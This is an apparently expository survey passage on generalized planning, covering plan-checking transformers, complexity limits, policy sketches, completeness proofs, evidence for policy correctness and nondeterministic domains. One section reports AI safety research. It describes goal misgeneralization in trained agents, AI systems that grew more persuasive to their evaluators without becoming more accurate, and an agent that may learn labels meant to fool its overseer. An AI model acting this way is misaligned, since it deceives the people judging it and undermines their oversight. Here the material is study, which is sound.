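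Counting fails in some other domains. Suppose one action puts a red ball into a bag and another removes all the red balls. After "add, add, remove", the bag contains no red balls, but the count is 2 − 1 = 1. The transformer would instead have to find the last action that affected the bag. In the game Lights Out, where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, the transformer has to determine whether the number of presses affecting a light is odd or even. Transformers are known to have difficulty generalizing both tasks to longer sequences.

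Sarrof and colleagues introduce C\*-RASP to study plans with new objects. It is a small programming language for computations that transformers can learn to generalize. Its programs can count and can check whether two tokens refer to the same object, but can't depend on particular object names. Sarrof and colleagues prove that C\*-RASP can express plan checking for every well-formed or delete-free domain, but not for some other domains.

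The experiments trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on plans with 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans with 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed and delete-free domains, even when the number of objects grew. It declined with plan length in the version of the ball domain where counting fails. In Lights Out, accuracy was no better than chance when an action's effects depended on the current state. The models generalized perfectly on a well-formed version of the game, which had a separate action for each combination of lights. Well-formed domains are common. The problem generators for 70% of the domains in the 2023 competition's learning track produce only well-formed instances.

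The generalization theorem concerns an idealized learning procedure that, for each length m, selects the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length m/2. If C\*-RASP can express the task, then for every m above some threshold, the selected transformer is correct on all inputs up to length m. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, and it allows a different transformer for each m. Real training uses a finite sample and may not find the simplest solution. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect generalization in certain domains, and the experiments support this, but it doesn't prove that any particular trained transformer is correct on longer plans.

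## What can be guaranteed where no compact policy exists?

A learner may fail to find a general policy because its features are poor or its network is weak. But in some domains, complexity theory gives strong reason to believe that no policy can be both quick to follow and correct on every instance. The guarantees that remain depend on which of these causes the failure.

### Why Sokoban resists

Suppose a general policy solves every solvable instance of size n in at most p(n) moves, where p is a polynomial, and an agent can compute each move in polynomial time. The agent can then find a plan for any solvable instance in polynomial time by following the policy. It can also tell whether an instance is solvable, because if it hasn't reached the goal after p(n) moves, no plan exists.

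Policies made of rules usually choose each action in polynomial time and have polynomially long runs. Bonet (2022) assumes in *Feature-based Generalized Policies and Guarantees* that features take at most linear time to compute and have at most linearly many values. Action schemas have a fixed number of arguments, so an instance has only polynomially many actions to compare with the rules. If SIEVE accepts a policy, the policy's runs are polynomially long.

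In Sokoban with any number of stones, deciding whether a level is solvable is PSPACE-complete, as Culberson proved in 1997. A policy with both properties would decide this in polynomial time, and so would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. No such policy exists if P ≠ PSPACE, the widely believed assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory need more than polynomial time.

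The argument applies to neural policies too, since a fixed network takes polynomial time to choose a move. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) conclude that fixed-size networks probably can't solve Sokoban in general. Aichmüller and colleagues therefore also use their network to guide a search in such domains. A search like weighted A* is complete, so it finds a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory, but there is no useful limit on how much of either it will need.

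The argument does not rule out a policy that is quick to evaluate but produces exponentially long plans. For example, each instance of a domain could describe a computer with limited memory, where the only action is to run the computer's next step and the goal is for it to halt. Deciding whether an instance is solvable is PSPACE-complete, but the policy of always taking the only available action solves every solvable instance.

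The argument also doesn't apply to Sokoban with a single stone. On a grid with n cells, the worker and the stone can occupy at most n² combinations of positions, so an ordinary search finds a plan in polynomial time. Complexity therefore doesn't explain why GENEX needed 50 rules for that version.

### Shortest plans and good enough plans

Whether a domain has a compact policy can depend on how good the plans have to be. In full Blocksworld, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. These plans are never very long, so a policy that was quick to follow and always optimal would imply P = NP. If plans don't have to be optimal, the strategy that D2L learned solves every instance by putting misplaced blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up.

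Its plans are also at most twice as long as the shortest possible plans. Any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, because the block is either in the wrong place or above a block that has to move. The strategy moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its goal position, and does not move the other blocks.

Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Neither can move directly to its new place because the other is in the way. The simple strategy puts both on the table and then stacks them, which takes four moves. A shortest plan takes three moves: put A on the table, move C onto B, and move A onto D. When many such deadlocks overlap, finding the smallest set of blocks to put aside is hard.

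In Blocksworld, accepting plans up to twice the minimum length makes a general policy possible. Other domains don't require longer plans. The two-rule policy for clearing a block is both general and optimal. In Gripper, a policy could fill both grippers before each trip and still be easy to follow. D2L's Gripper plans are longer only because it penalizes complex features.

### When the features are the obstacle

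A program can easily solve Logistics by delivering the packages one at a time by truck and plane. The networks and feature grammars that fail on it fail because they can't connect a package, its truck and the truck's city. A richer language can remove this obstacle, as the extra atoms and the pair-based network did. But no choice of features makes full Sokoban easy if P ≠ PSPACE.

In *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aichmüller and Geffner (2024) distinguish two problems with features. Some require long formulas, which make the pool too large for a logic solver. Others cannot be expressed in the grammar at all.

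Sometimes the state lacks information that a policy requires. The nine-rule policy for Towers of Hanoi depends on whether the smallest disk or another one moves next, but an ordinary state doesn't include this. Bonet and Geffner therefore add an atom whose truth value flips with every move.

A failed learning run doesn't show which obstacle caused the failure. In Rovers, GENEX found no policy, but the program that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote in Lean provably solves every valid instance. This suggests that the features were the problem, although the Lean proof doesn't bound the program's running time.

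### Can an algorithm tell whether a general plan exists?

Hu and De Giacomo handle a finite set of problems by combining them into one large planning problem that runs them side by side. Its state records the current state of each problem, which problems have produced the same observations so far, and which have finished. Problems with the same observations so far must receive the same action, because the agent can't tell them apart.

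Suppose the robot that has to reach the last cell of a row is given two instances, a row of three cells and a row of five. It sees only whether it is at the end, so its first two moves must be the same in both rows. After two moves to the right, it sees that it is at the end of the shorter row but not of the longer one, so the plan can stop in one and continue in the other. A solution to the combined problem gives a single plan that branches on observations, and if there is no solution, no general plan exists.

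This method is as efficient as the problem allows in the worst case, but the worst case is very hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the input lists every state and EXPSPACE-complete if the input uses compact descriptions. EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

Some infinite sets are decidable too. In the one-dimensional problems described earlier, instances differ in a number that actions can only lower. Hu and De Giacomo study a version in which each action lowers the number by at most one, and the rest of the state consists of m true-or-false properties. They prove that the infinite set has a general plan if and only if the instances where the number starts anywhere from 0 to 2ᵐ have one, so with three properties it is enough to check nine instances.

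The proof relies on repetition, as the earlier correctness result did. On the largest instance, the number passes through 2ᵐ + 1 values, but there are only 2ᵐ combinations of properties, so some combination occurs twice. Redirecting the plan from the second occurrence back to the first creates a loop that handles any larger number. Finding a plan for the whole infinite set therefore still takes at most exponential memory.

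No algorithm can decide, for every infinite set of instances that a program can generate, whether a general plan exists. Given any program M, a generator can produce instance n by running M for n steps. If M is still running, the generator outputs an instance that one fixed action solves. If M has stopped, it outputs an unsolvable instance. A general plan exists exactly when M never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether one exists would solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes entirely from how the set is described, since each instance is trivial.

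### Sketches: rules for subgoals

Even when planning is easy, a learner may not find a policy that chooses every move correctly. It can instead look for rules that choose subgoals and leave the moves to a short search. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduced these sets of rules, called policy sketches.

A sketch rule has the same form as a policy rule, C ↦ E, but the two states it relates can be any number of moves apart instead of just one. If state s satisfies C and the features change from s to t as E specifies, then t is a subgoal from s.

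In Delivery, an agent on a grid carries packages to a target cell, one at a time. Let H be true when the agent holds a package, and let u count the undelivered packages, including the one it holds. One sketch has two rules:

- {¬H} ↦ {H}: get hold of a package.
- {u > 0} ↦ {u↓, H?}: deliver a package.

Neither rule specifies a route. But the first rule requires u to stay the same, so the agent can't satisfy it by picking up a package it has already delivered.

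The agent searches for the nearest state that is a subgoal or a goal state, goes there, and searches again. It never backtracks to an earlier subgoal. An older method uses the same procedure, but its subgoal in every domain is to reduce the number of unachieved goal atoms. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) gives handwritten sketches with which the search provably runs in polynomial time in domains where the older method fails. The search also works with a simulator that shows the atoms in each state but not the action schemas.

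### Why bounded width makes the search polynomial

The search for the next subgoal is called IW(k). It explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps a state only if it contains a set of at most k atoms that no earlier state contained. IW(1), for example, keeps a state only if it contains an atom that was not true in any earlier state. The lookahead policy from 2026 uses a relaxed version of this search.

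The width of a problem indicates how large k has to be. It is the smallest k for which there is a chain t₀, t₁, …, tₘ of sets of at most k atoms such that:

1. t₀ is true in the initial state.
2. Every shortest plan for reaching tᵢ becomes a shortest plan for tᵢ₊₁ when one suitable action is added.
3. Every shortest plan for tₘ is a shortest plan for the whole problem.

Problems that take at most one move have width 0, and unsolvable problems have infinite width. If C is on B, B is on A, and the goal is to clear A, the chain is clear(C), holding(C), ontable(C), holding(B). Each set in the chain contains one atom, so the width is 1. A taller tower makes the chain longer, but the width stays at 1.

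IW(k) solves every problem of width k. Suppose the search has reached tᵢ by a shortest plan. It keeps the first state that contains tᵢ, because no earlier state contained tᵢ. By the second condition, one more action extends this plan to a shortest plan for tᵢ₊₁. By induction, the search reaches the goal.

IW(k) expands a limited number of states because each one must contain a set of at most k atoms that no earlier state contained. In an instance with N atoms, it expands at most about Nᵏ states, which is polynomial in N when k is fixed. Delivery on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 packages has 2,121 atoms and more than 10⁴² possible states. IW(1) expands at most 2,121 of these states, and IW(2) at most about 2.25 million.

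Full Delivery has unbounded width because a chain would have to record every package already delivered. The sketch avoids this by starting a new search after each subgoal. A chain for picking up a package needs only the agent's successive positions, followed by the atom for holding the package. Once the agent holds the package, positions are again enough, since the agent still holds it after taking a shortest route to any cell. Each search therefore has width 1, and 20 packages take 40 searches.

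| Subgoals in the Delivery sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | unbounded |
| Pick up a package | 1 | unbounded |
| Deliver a package | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up a package, deliver a package | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus each step towards a package or the target | 0 | 0 |

The total time also depends on the number of subgoals. SIEVE's limit on the length of a policy's runs also applies to sketches, so a sketch that SIEVE accepts, with ℓ numerical features of the usual kind, leads to at most on the order of Nˡ subgoals. Bonet and Geffner prove that if such a sketch has width at most k on every instance in a class, the agent solves them all in polynomial time. The width condition also rules out dead ends, since a search that starts in one has infinite width.

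A general policy is a sketch of width 0, because each of its subgoals is one move away. Suitable features can reduce the width to 0. Stacking a block x on a block y has width 2, but *On Policy Reuse* (2024) describes a policy for it that uses four features: the number of blocks above x or y, whether x is on y, whether the gripper holds a block, and whether that block is x.

With a wider sketch, the agent has to search on every instance, and its plans may be longer than necessary even though each search finds a shortest route to a subgoal. But the guarantee still covers infinitely many instances, so sketches help when a policy is hard to express or learn. The guarantee doesn't extend to full Sokoban, where planning itself is intractable, because a terminating sketch of bounded width would solve it in polynomial time.

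Mao and colleagues connect a related measure to neural networks. They work backwards from the goal and count how many achieved conditions a planner must protect at once. To clear B when A is on it, for example, the planner must clear A, free the gripper without covering A again, and then lift A, so it has to protect only one condition at a time. For single-atom goals in Blocksworld and Logistics, the count doesn't grow with the number of objects, so a network of fixed breadth can represent a policy. The network may still need more layers as the number of objects grows, as GNNs do for tall towers.

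### Learned sketches and their proofs

In *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) learn sketches much as D2L learns policies. A logic solver selects features and up to six rules, minimizing the number of rules plus the total complexity of the features. Every alive training state must have a subgoal that the search can reach with the chosen width, any dead end that satisfies a rule must be farther away than that subgoal, and subgoals must not form a cycle.

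Across nine domains, the method learned width-0 sketches for six, width-1 sketches for all nine, and width-2 sketches for eight. The width-1 sketches solved all 30 larger test instances in each domain, while the planner LAMA solved only 9 in Childsnack and none in Spanner. Learning could be slow. For Childsnack, the solver ran for more than two and a half days on 32 processor cores.

The Gripper results illustrate what a greater width costs:

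| Width | Rules | Subgoals | Longest time on a test instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | single moves | 4 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | pick up a ball, drop a ball in room B | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | get one more ball into room B | 656 seconds |

The solver guarantees these properties only on the training instances. Drexler and colleagues prove by hand that learned sketches for several domains never cycle and have the intended width on every instance. In Spanner, the width-1 sketch has a single rule, {} ↦ {a↓}, where a is the number of spanners not yet picked up plus the number of loose nuts. Each subgoal lowers a and no action raises it, so the subgoals can't form a cycle.

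The man always goes to the nearest subgoal. Picking up a spanner where he stands takes one move, while a subgoal that requires walking takes at least two. He therefore takes every spanner before moving on and avoids the dead ends, even though the rule doesn't explicitly forbid leaving a spanner behind. To reach the next spanner or the nuts, the search needs to track only one atom at a time, his position.

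Drexler, Seipp and Geffner used sketches in 2023 to learn hierarchical policies, which break wide rules into narrower ones until each subgoal is a single move. Aichmüller and Geffner replaced the sketch rules with a neural network that chooses among the states IW(k) can reach. In Delivery with N packages, the network used 2N searches at width 1 and N at width 2, the same numbers that the handwritten sketches need. These counts come from test instances, and the method has no formal guarantee that the network's subgoals avoid cycles and dead ends on other instances.

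The 2026 lookahead policy also loses the guarantee that its search will find the goal when the problem has width 1. Aichmüller and colleagues simplified its test for new atoms, so the search can discard a state that IW(1) would have kept.

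## What do these proofs teach about behaviour outside the training data?

Suppose a robot has to chop down a tree, and each chop makes the trunk one unit thinner. If all its practice trees were three units thick, the plans "chop three times" and "chop until the tree is down" would both succeed on every one. On a tree four units thick, only the second plan works. Belle uses this example in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* to argue that such plans are hard to judge without a precise specification of what they should achieve. Both plans do equally well in practice, so the reason for preferring the second has to come from a statement about trees the robot hasn't met.

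### What the proofs have in common

Proofs that a policy solves every instance tend to have the same five parts, whether a person, a logic solver or Lean checks them. A small program from Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*, contains all five. Block x is in one tower and block y in another, and the goal is to put x on y. Let a be the number of blocks above x, and b the number above y. The program has three lines:

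1. While b ≠ 0, take the top block off y's tower.
2. While a ≠ 0, take the top block off x's tower.
3. Put x on y.

An earlier method can generate programs of this kind from a sample of initial states, but it doesn't guarantee that they work from other initial states. Fang and colleagues translate a program into formulas that give the value of every variable after k rounds of each loop. If b blocks start above y, b − k remain after k rounds of the first loop, so the loop ends after exactly b rounds. The same reasoning applies to x's tower, after which the last step is possible and achieves the goal. No algorithm can check such formulas for every program, but for one class of programs they reduce to a form of integer arithmetic that algorithms can always decide.

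The proof depends on a stated class of instances, in which both blocks start with others above them and x isn't on y. If x started on y, the program would end with an impossible action, because the last step requires that x not already be on y.

The policy also needs a description that doesn't grow with the instance. The program has three lines for towers of any height, whereas a list of moves would need a separate proof for each pair of heights. The program that Sarrof and colleagues construct to check plans over a fixed set of objects has one line for each concrete action, so a new object would require new lines.

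An invariant keeps the run within the situations the argument covers. In the tower program, the invariant is that b is never negative. If b could be −1, the loop would continue because −1 isn't zero, but there would be no block to remove.

The run must end because a measure of progress, the sum a + b, falls by one each time the program removes a block. If the program could also put blocks back, the loop might never end, even if every move were legal.

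Finally, a trusted checker has to confirm that the argument has no gaps. A decision procedure for arithmetic checks the argument for the tower program, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs by Stein and colleagues. The handwritten proofs by Francès and colleagues are checked only by readers, who may overlook a missing case.

None of these parts refers to the training data, so the proof covers every instance in the class, however unusual it is and however the policy was found.

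### Four kinds of evidence

Most policies don't have such a proof, so people rely on weaker evidence. The simplest is coverage, which describes only the tested instances. If those instances were drawn at random, statistics can extend the result to the whole distribution they came from.

Suppose a policy solves 300 out of 300 test instances, each drawn independently from the same distribution. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

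p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it were higher, fewer than 5% of such test runs would finish without a failure. N tests without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/N. The 100 random Blocksworld instances that D2L's policy solved give a limit of 3%, and a limit of one in a million would require about three million tests.

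This limit holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If every test had 10 to 30 blocks, the policy could fail on every instance with 31 blocks and the calculated limit would be the same. The limit also assumes that the tester chose the policy before testing it. If someone tests five policies on the same 300 instances and reports one that passed them all, a safe limit is about 1.5%, because each of the five had a chance of passing by luck.

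*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a more systematic version called statistical model checking. A program simulates many runs in which the network chooses the actions, then estimates how often a property holds and how large the error in that estimate may be. Other methods search for failures instead of sampling at random, for example by repeatedly modifying the most promising test cases. They can find rare failures sooner, but if they find none, we can't estimate a failure rate from the result because the tests weren't a random sample.

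A certificate for small perturbations covers every input in a region, such as all inputs within a small distance of a given one. Suppose a network scores the action "left" as 3x − y and "right" as x + 2y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The score for "left" is then at least 2.4 and the score for "right" at most 1.7, so the network chooses "left" everywhere in the region. Verifying a real network requires such bounds for every layer, and they may be too loose to show which action the network chooses. In that case ProVe, one of the tools in the review by Mazouni and colleagues, splits the region and recomputes the bounds for each part. It can also calculate what percentage of the input space leads to a violation.

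Such a certificate covers infinitely many inputs, but they all have the same form. Adding a sixth block to a five-block tower changes that form because it adds an object. These certificates also concern single decisions, so they don't show that a run reaches the goal.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | The policy solved these instances. | A set of tests | All other instances |
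| Statistical bound | The failure rate on one distribution is probably below a limit. | Independent random tests | Other distributions and rare failures |
| Perturbation certificate | The network's decision is acceptable throughout a region. | The network's weights | Inputs outside the region, and whole runs |
| Proof over a class | The policy solves every instance that satisfies the constraints. | A formal model of the class and the actions | Anything the model gets wrong or omits |

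Testing a policy is still useful after proving it correct, because the proof applies to a formal model, whereas a test can use a real robot. Three hundred runs in a real warehouse might show that the gripper drops heavy boxes, which a proof could never show if its model assumes that the gripper doesn't.

### Which changes a proof covers

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives later. A proof over a class of instances covers every shift within that class, because it holds for each instance, however common or rare.

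| Change | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| More objects | Spanner with 500 nuts and 500 spanners | Yes |
| A new arrangement | All the spanners lie at one location in the corridor. | Yes |
| A new goal within the constraints | Blocksworld with a different set of goal towers | Yes |
| A new predicate | Some nuts are rusty and need oil first. | No |
| Changed dynamics | Spanners sometimes break when the man picks them up. | No |
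| A false observation | The initial state lists a used spanner as usable. | No |
| The wrong goal | The user also wanted the man back at the shed. | No |

The proof covers any instance that meets the constraints, however large. An instance with 500 nuts and 499 spanners is outside the class, even though it looks much like the one in the table. Because the constraints are formal, a program can check them on a new instance before the policy acts. A network's training data don't usually come with such a precise test, so it may be unclear whether an input is outside the range where the network works.

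The check examines only the description of the situation, so it can miss errors in that description. For example, a description that wrongly lists a used spanner as usable may still satisfy all the constraints. The check also won't detect a formal goal that differs from what the user wanted.

### Pursuing the wrong goal

A trained agent can keep its skills outside its training data and still fail. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the only reward came from the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and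 ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must be more probable under a mixture of policies that pursue some reward than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) covers any kind of learning and also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

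In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze task where the cheese was at first always in one corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide when the researchers varied the training by placing the cheese anywhere in a small region around it. The agent stopped doing this only when the region was quite large.

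A completeness proof can rule out this kind of failure. Suppose we prove that the agent gets the coin in every level of a class, and the class includes levels with the coin in any reachable place. The agent's policy can't be "run to the right-hand end", because that policy fails on some level with the coin elsewhere. But if the constraints that define the class place every coin at the right-hand end, the same policy is provably complete. The ambiguity in the training data is then an error in the constraints, though a person can at least notice it by reading them.

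The theorem also does not restrict what the policy does outside the class. A program that gets the coin in every valid level and jumps into a pit in all others satisfies the theorem. The theorem restricts what happens on the way to the goal only if the goal or the action model includes such restrictions.

A proof that a policy always reaches its goal does not help if the goal is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor substitute for the intended one. In one experiment it describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate. A proof that such a system always convinces its evaluators would not show that its answers are accurate. Greater skill can make the problem worse. *The Alignment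 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving its model of the world may make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how the training objective affects the problem by comparing average-case and worst-case training. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is in the corner of 99.9% of the training mazes, and its reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may return it. Random tests may also miss the flaw, because there is a 74% chance that 300 mazes from the same distribution all have the cheese in the corner.

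The worst-case method uses regret, the difference between a policy's reward in a maze and the best possible reward there. An adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, and the policy is trained to minimise its regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the following result for a policy that can see the whole maze.

*If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the specified mazes.*

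Because a policy's input includes the whole maze, some policy acts optimally in every maze, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore average regret of at most ε under any distribution of mazes.

Like a completeness proof, this result covers a whole set instead of one distribution. But it describes what ideal training would achieve and doesn't show that a particular network has achieved it. In the experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, but it sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. The method also requires training in mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour, with a correct reward signal in those mazes.

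Another approach is to predict what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments. A model that assigned each object a score predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often, and it was right for about 90% of the pairs it had not seen. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly.

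These agents generally followed shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Behaviour outside the training data can be regular in one set-up without following a rule that holds in another.

### When small cases are enough

Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem called parameterized verification, which is to show that a property holds for a system with any number of identical processes, such as computers that share a printer. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can do this for every system. According to *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (2013), the problem is undecidable even if each process has a small, fixed number of states.

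A system of n processes can imitate a simple computer with n memory cells if each process stores one cell and communicates with its neighbours. A program that eventually halts uses only finitely many cells, so a system with enough processes can reach the halting state. An algorithm that could tell whether systems of every size avoid this state would therefore solve the halting problem.

Some families of systems have a cutoff, a number c such that any property that holds for all sizes up to c holds for every size. Emerson and Namjoshi proved cutoffs for token rings, in which processes in a circle pass round a token that gives its holder permission to act. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) lists a cutoff of two for properties of a single process and three for properties of a process and its neighbour. These cutoffs are small because a process observes only that the token leaves and later returns.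 If the property doesn't count steps, it doesn't matter how many other processes held the token in between.

Any single system and property trivially has a cutoff, which is the smallest size at which the property fails, or any number if it never fails. But knowing that a cutoff exists doesn't help find it. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a system in which no process can reach a certain state unless there are at least 16 processes. If reaching that state is an error, the system passes an exhaustive check of every size from 1 to 15. For some systems that communicate by broadcast, the cutoff can be too large to be useful in practice.

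A useful cutoff therefore needs its own proof. *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (2021) describes how a person usually proves the cutoff by hand, and software then checks the systems up to that size. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) reports that, in general, families of systems whose processes synchronize in pairs have no common cutoff.

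Planning has gone through the same steps. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) recounts that Levesque proposed choosing a limit for the number that varies between instances and testing looping plans on values up to that limit. This gives no guarantee beyond the limit unless someone proves that the limit is a cutoff. In *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, Hu and Levesque proved that finite checks are enough for their restricted class of problems and built a planner on this result.

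The same reasoning applies to learning from small examples. Two blocks are not a cutoff for clearing a block, because a one-rule policy that works with two blocks fails on a tower of three. Five blocks were enough for D2L to find a correct policy, but researchers know this because they proved the policy correct afterwards. Similarly, a method called invisible invariants computes an invariant for a small system, generalizes it to all sizes, and then checks that the result is an invariant. Because of this check, the small system only has to suggest the right invariant.

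### Applying the lessons to large learned systems

The best argument for applying these lessons to large neural networks is that nobody has to verify a network whose output a program can check. When GPT-5.6-Sol writes a plan and a proof in Lean, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or what it was trained on. Stein and colleagues point to similar work on ordinary software, in which a language model translates a program and writes a proof that the translation is equivalent to the original. They also describe planners that issue a certificate with each answer, for example to show that a problem has no solution. An independent program checks the certificate, so users can rely on that answer even if nobody has proved that the planner is always correct.

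Developers can also use parts of the approach without a complete proof. They can write down the class of inputs that a system should handle, test separately inside and outside that class, and train against the worst cases instead of the average. Each step makes it clearer what a good test result covers.

The argument against applying these proofs to a large network acting on its own is that it lacks most of what they rely on. Its description is fixed, but consists of billions of numbers that don't separate into a few cases. Its inputs may be ordinary language or images, which nobody has defined as a formal class. Researchers also don't know of an invariant that its internal state preserves, or a quantity that falls with each step towards an open-ended goal. Even for much smaller networks with memory, the verification method that Mazouni and colleagues review covers only a limited number of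 steps and scales poorly.

Cutoffs are no easier to transfer, because they depend on a known structure, such as identical processes that exchange one token. No comparable theorem shows that everything a language model might do in a long task already appears in short ones. Training can also fail to determine what the model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to label computer code, with training labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to deceive the engineer.

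These proofs therefore give much more reason for optimism about the programs a model writes than about the model itself. But if a model writes a proven program and can still choose actions without running it, the proof covers only the actions that come from the program.

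## What remains of a guarantee when the world differs from the model?

The completeness proofs assume that each action has exactly the effects in its description. Suppose instead that a gripper is clearing a target block. In each cycle, it removes a block from above the target with probability 0.9 and knocks an extra block onto the tower with probability 0.1.

The original termination proof no longer applies, because it required that n, the number of blocks above the target, never rise. The gripper could now gain and lose blocks forever. But n still falls by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per cycle on average, so clearing ten blocks takes about 10/0.8 = 12.5 cycles. If there are plenty of spare blocks, about 99% of runs finish within 20 cycles, but no number of cycles is guaranteed to be enough.

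A plan computed in advance is more fragile. The Lean programs by Stein and colleagues return a complete list of actions. If the man in Spanner fails to pick up one spanner and follows the rest of the list, he may reach the gate with too few. Rerunning the program from the current state is only certain to help if that state satisfies the validity constraints. These require every nut to be loose, so the theorem doesn't cover a restart after he has tightened one. A policy that chooses each move from the current state avoids this problem if it can solve the instance from every state an accident might produce.

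### Policies for uncertain outcomes

In a fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) domain, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurs. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, adapt D2L's method to such domains. They convert the problem into ordinary planning:

1. Replace each uncertain action with several ordinary ones, one for each outcome, as if the agent could choose what happens.
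2. Find a general policy that solves the resulting problems from every alive state.
3. Forbid any action that could lead to a dead end, even if its other outcomes are good.

If the outcome the policy relies on occurs, the agent makes progress. If a different one occurs, the agent is still in an alive state, and the policy can start from there as it would on a new instance.

This argument also assumes fairness, which means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. A policy solves a FOND problem if every maximal fair run reaches the goal. When each outcome has a fixed positive probability, unfair runs have a total probability of zero, so such a policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

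Fairness can fail when repeated accidents have a common cause. If one block is too greasy to hold, the gripper may drop it every time. Even when fairness holds, reaching the goal can take an extremely long time. Suppose the clumsy gripper's two probabilities were swapped and at most 20 blocks could be above the target. The gripper would still clear the target with probability 1, but starting from ten blocks it would need more than 10¹⁹ cycles on average.

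The learned policies consist of rules and constraints. An action is allowed if at least one of its outcomes fits a rule and none satisfies a constraint. One example is Acrobatics, in which an acrobat has to reach the end of a beam whose only ladder is at the start. She may fall while walking along the beam. She can also jump over a segment, but then she may fall and break her leg, after which she can't move. The policy's features are her distance d from the goal, whether she is up on the beam (U), and whether her leg is broken (B):

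- {U, d > 0, ¬B} ↦ {d↓}: on the beam, move towards the goal.
- {¬U, ¬B} ↦ {U} or {d↑}: on the ground, climb the ladder or move back towards it.
- Constraint {B, ¬U}: never risk being on the ground with a broken leg.

A successful jump would fit the first rule, but the constraint forbids jumping because the jump could fail. So she walks, and returns to the ladder whenever she falls.

Hofmann and Geffner proved by hand that their policies solve every solvable instance of Acrobatics, Doors, Islands and a version of Blocksworld without a gripper. Their proofs, like those by Francès and colleagues, use a function γ that measures progress. But here only one outcome of each allowed action has to lower γ, provided that the policy always has a move and never enters a dead end. In Acrobatics, γ can be the number of moves left if the acrobat doesn't fall again. For the clumsy gripper, it can be n if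 each cycle counts as one action.

The learned policies solved all the test problems in 7 of 12 domains. The number of domains rose to 9 when the constraints described bad transitions instead of bad states. In the other 3, the logic problem became too large for the solver. Hofmann and Geffner add that their policies may withstand random disturbances that the model doesn't include, as long as these create no new dead ends.

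### Bounds on the probability of failure

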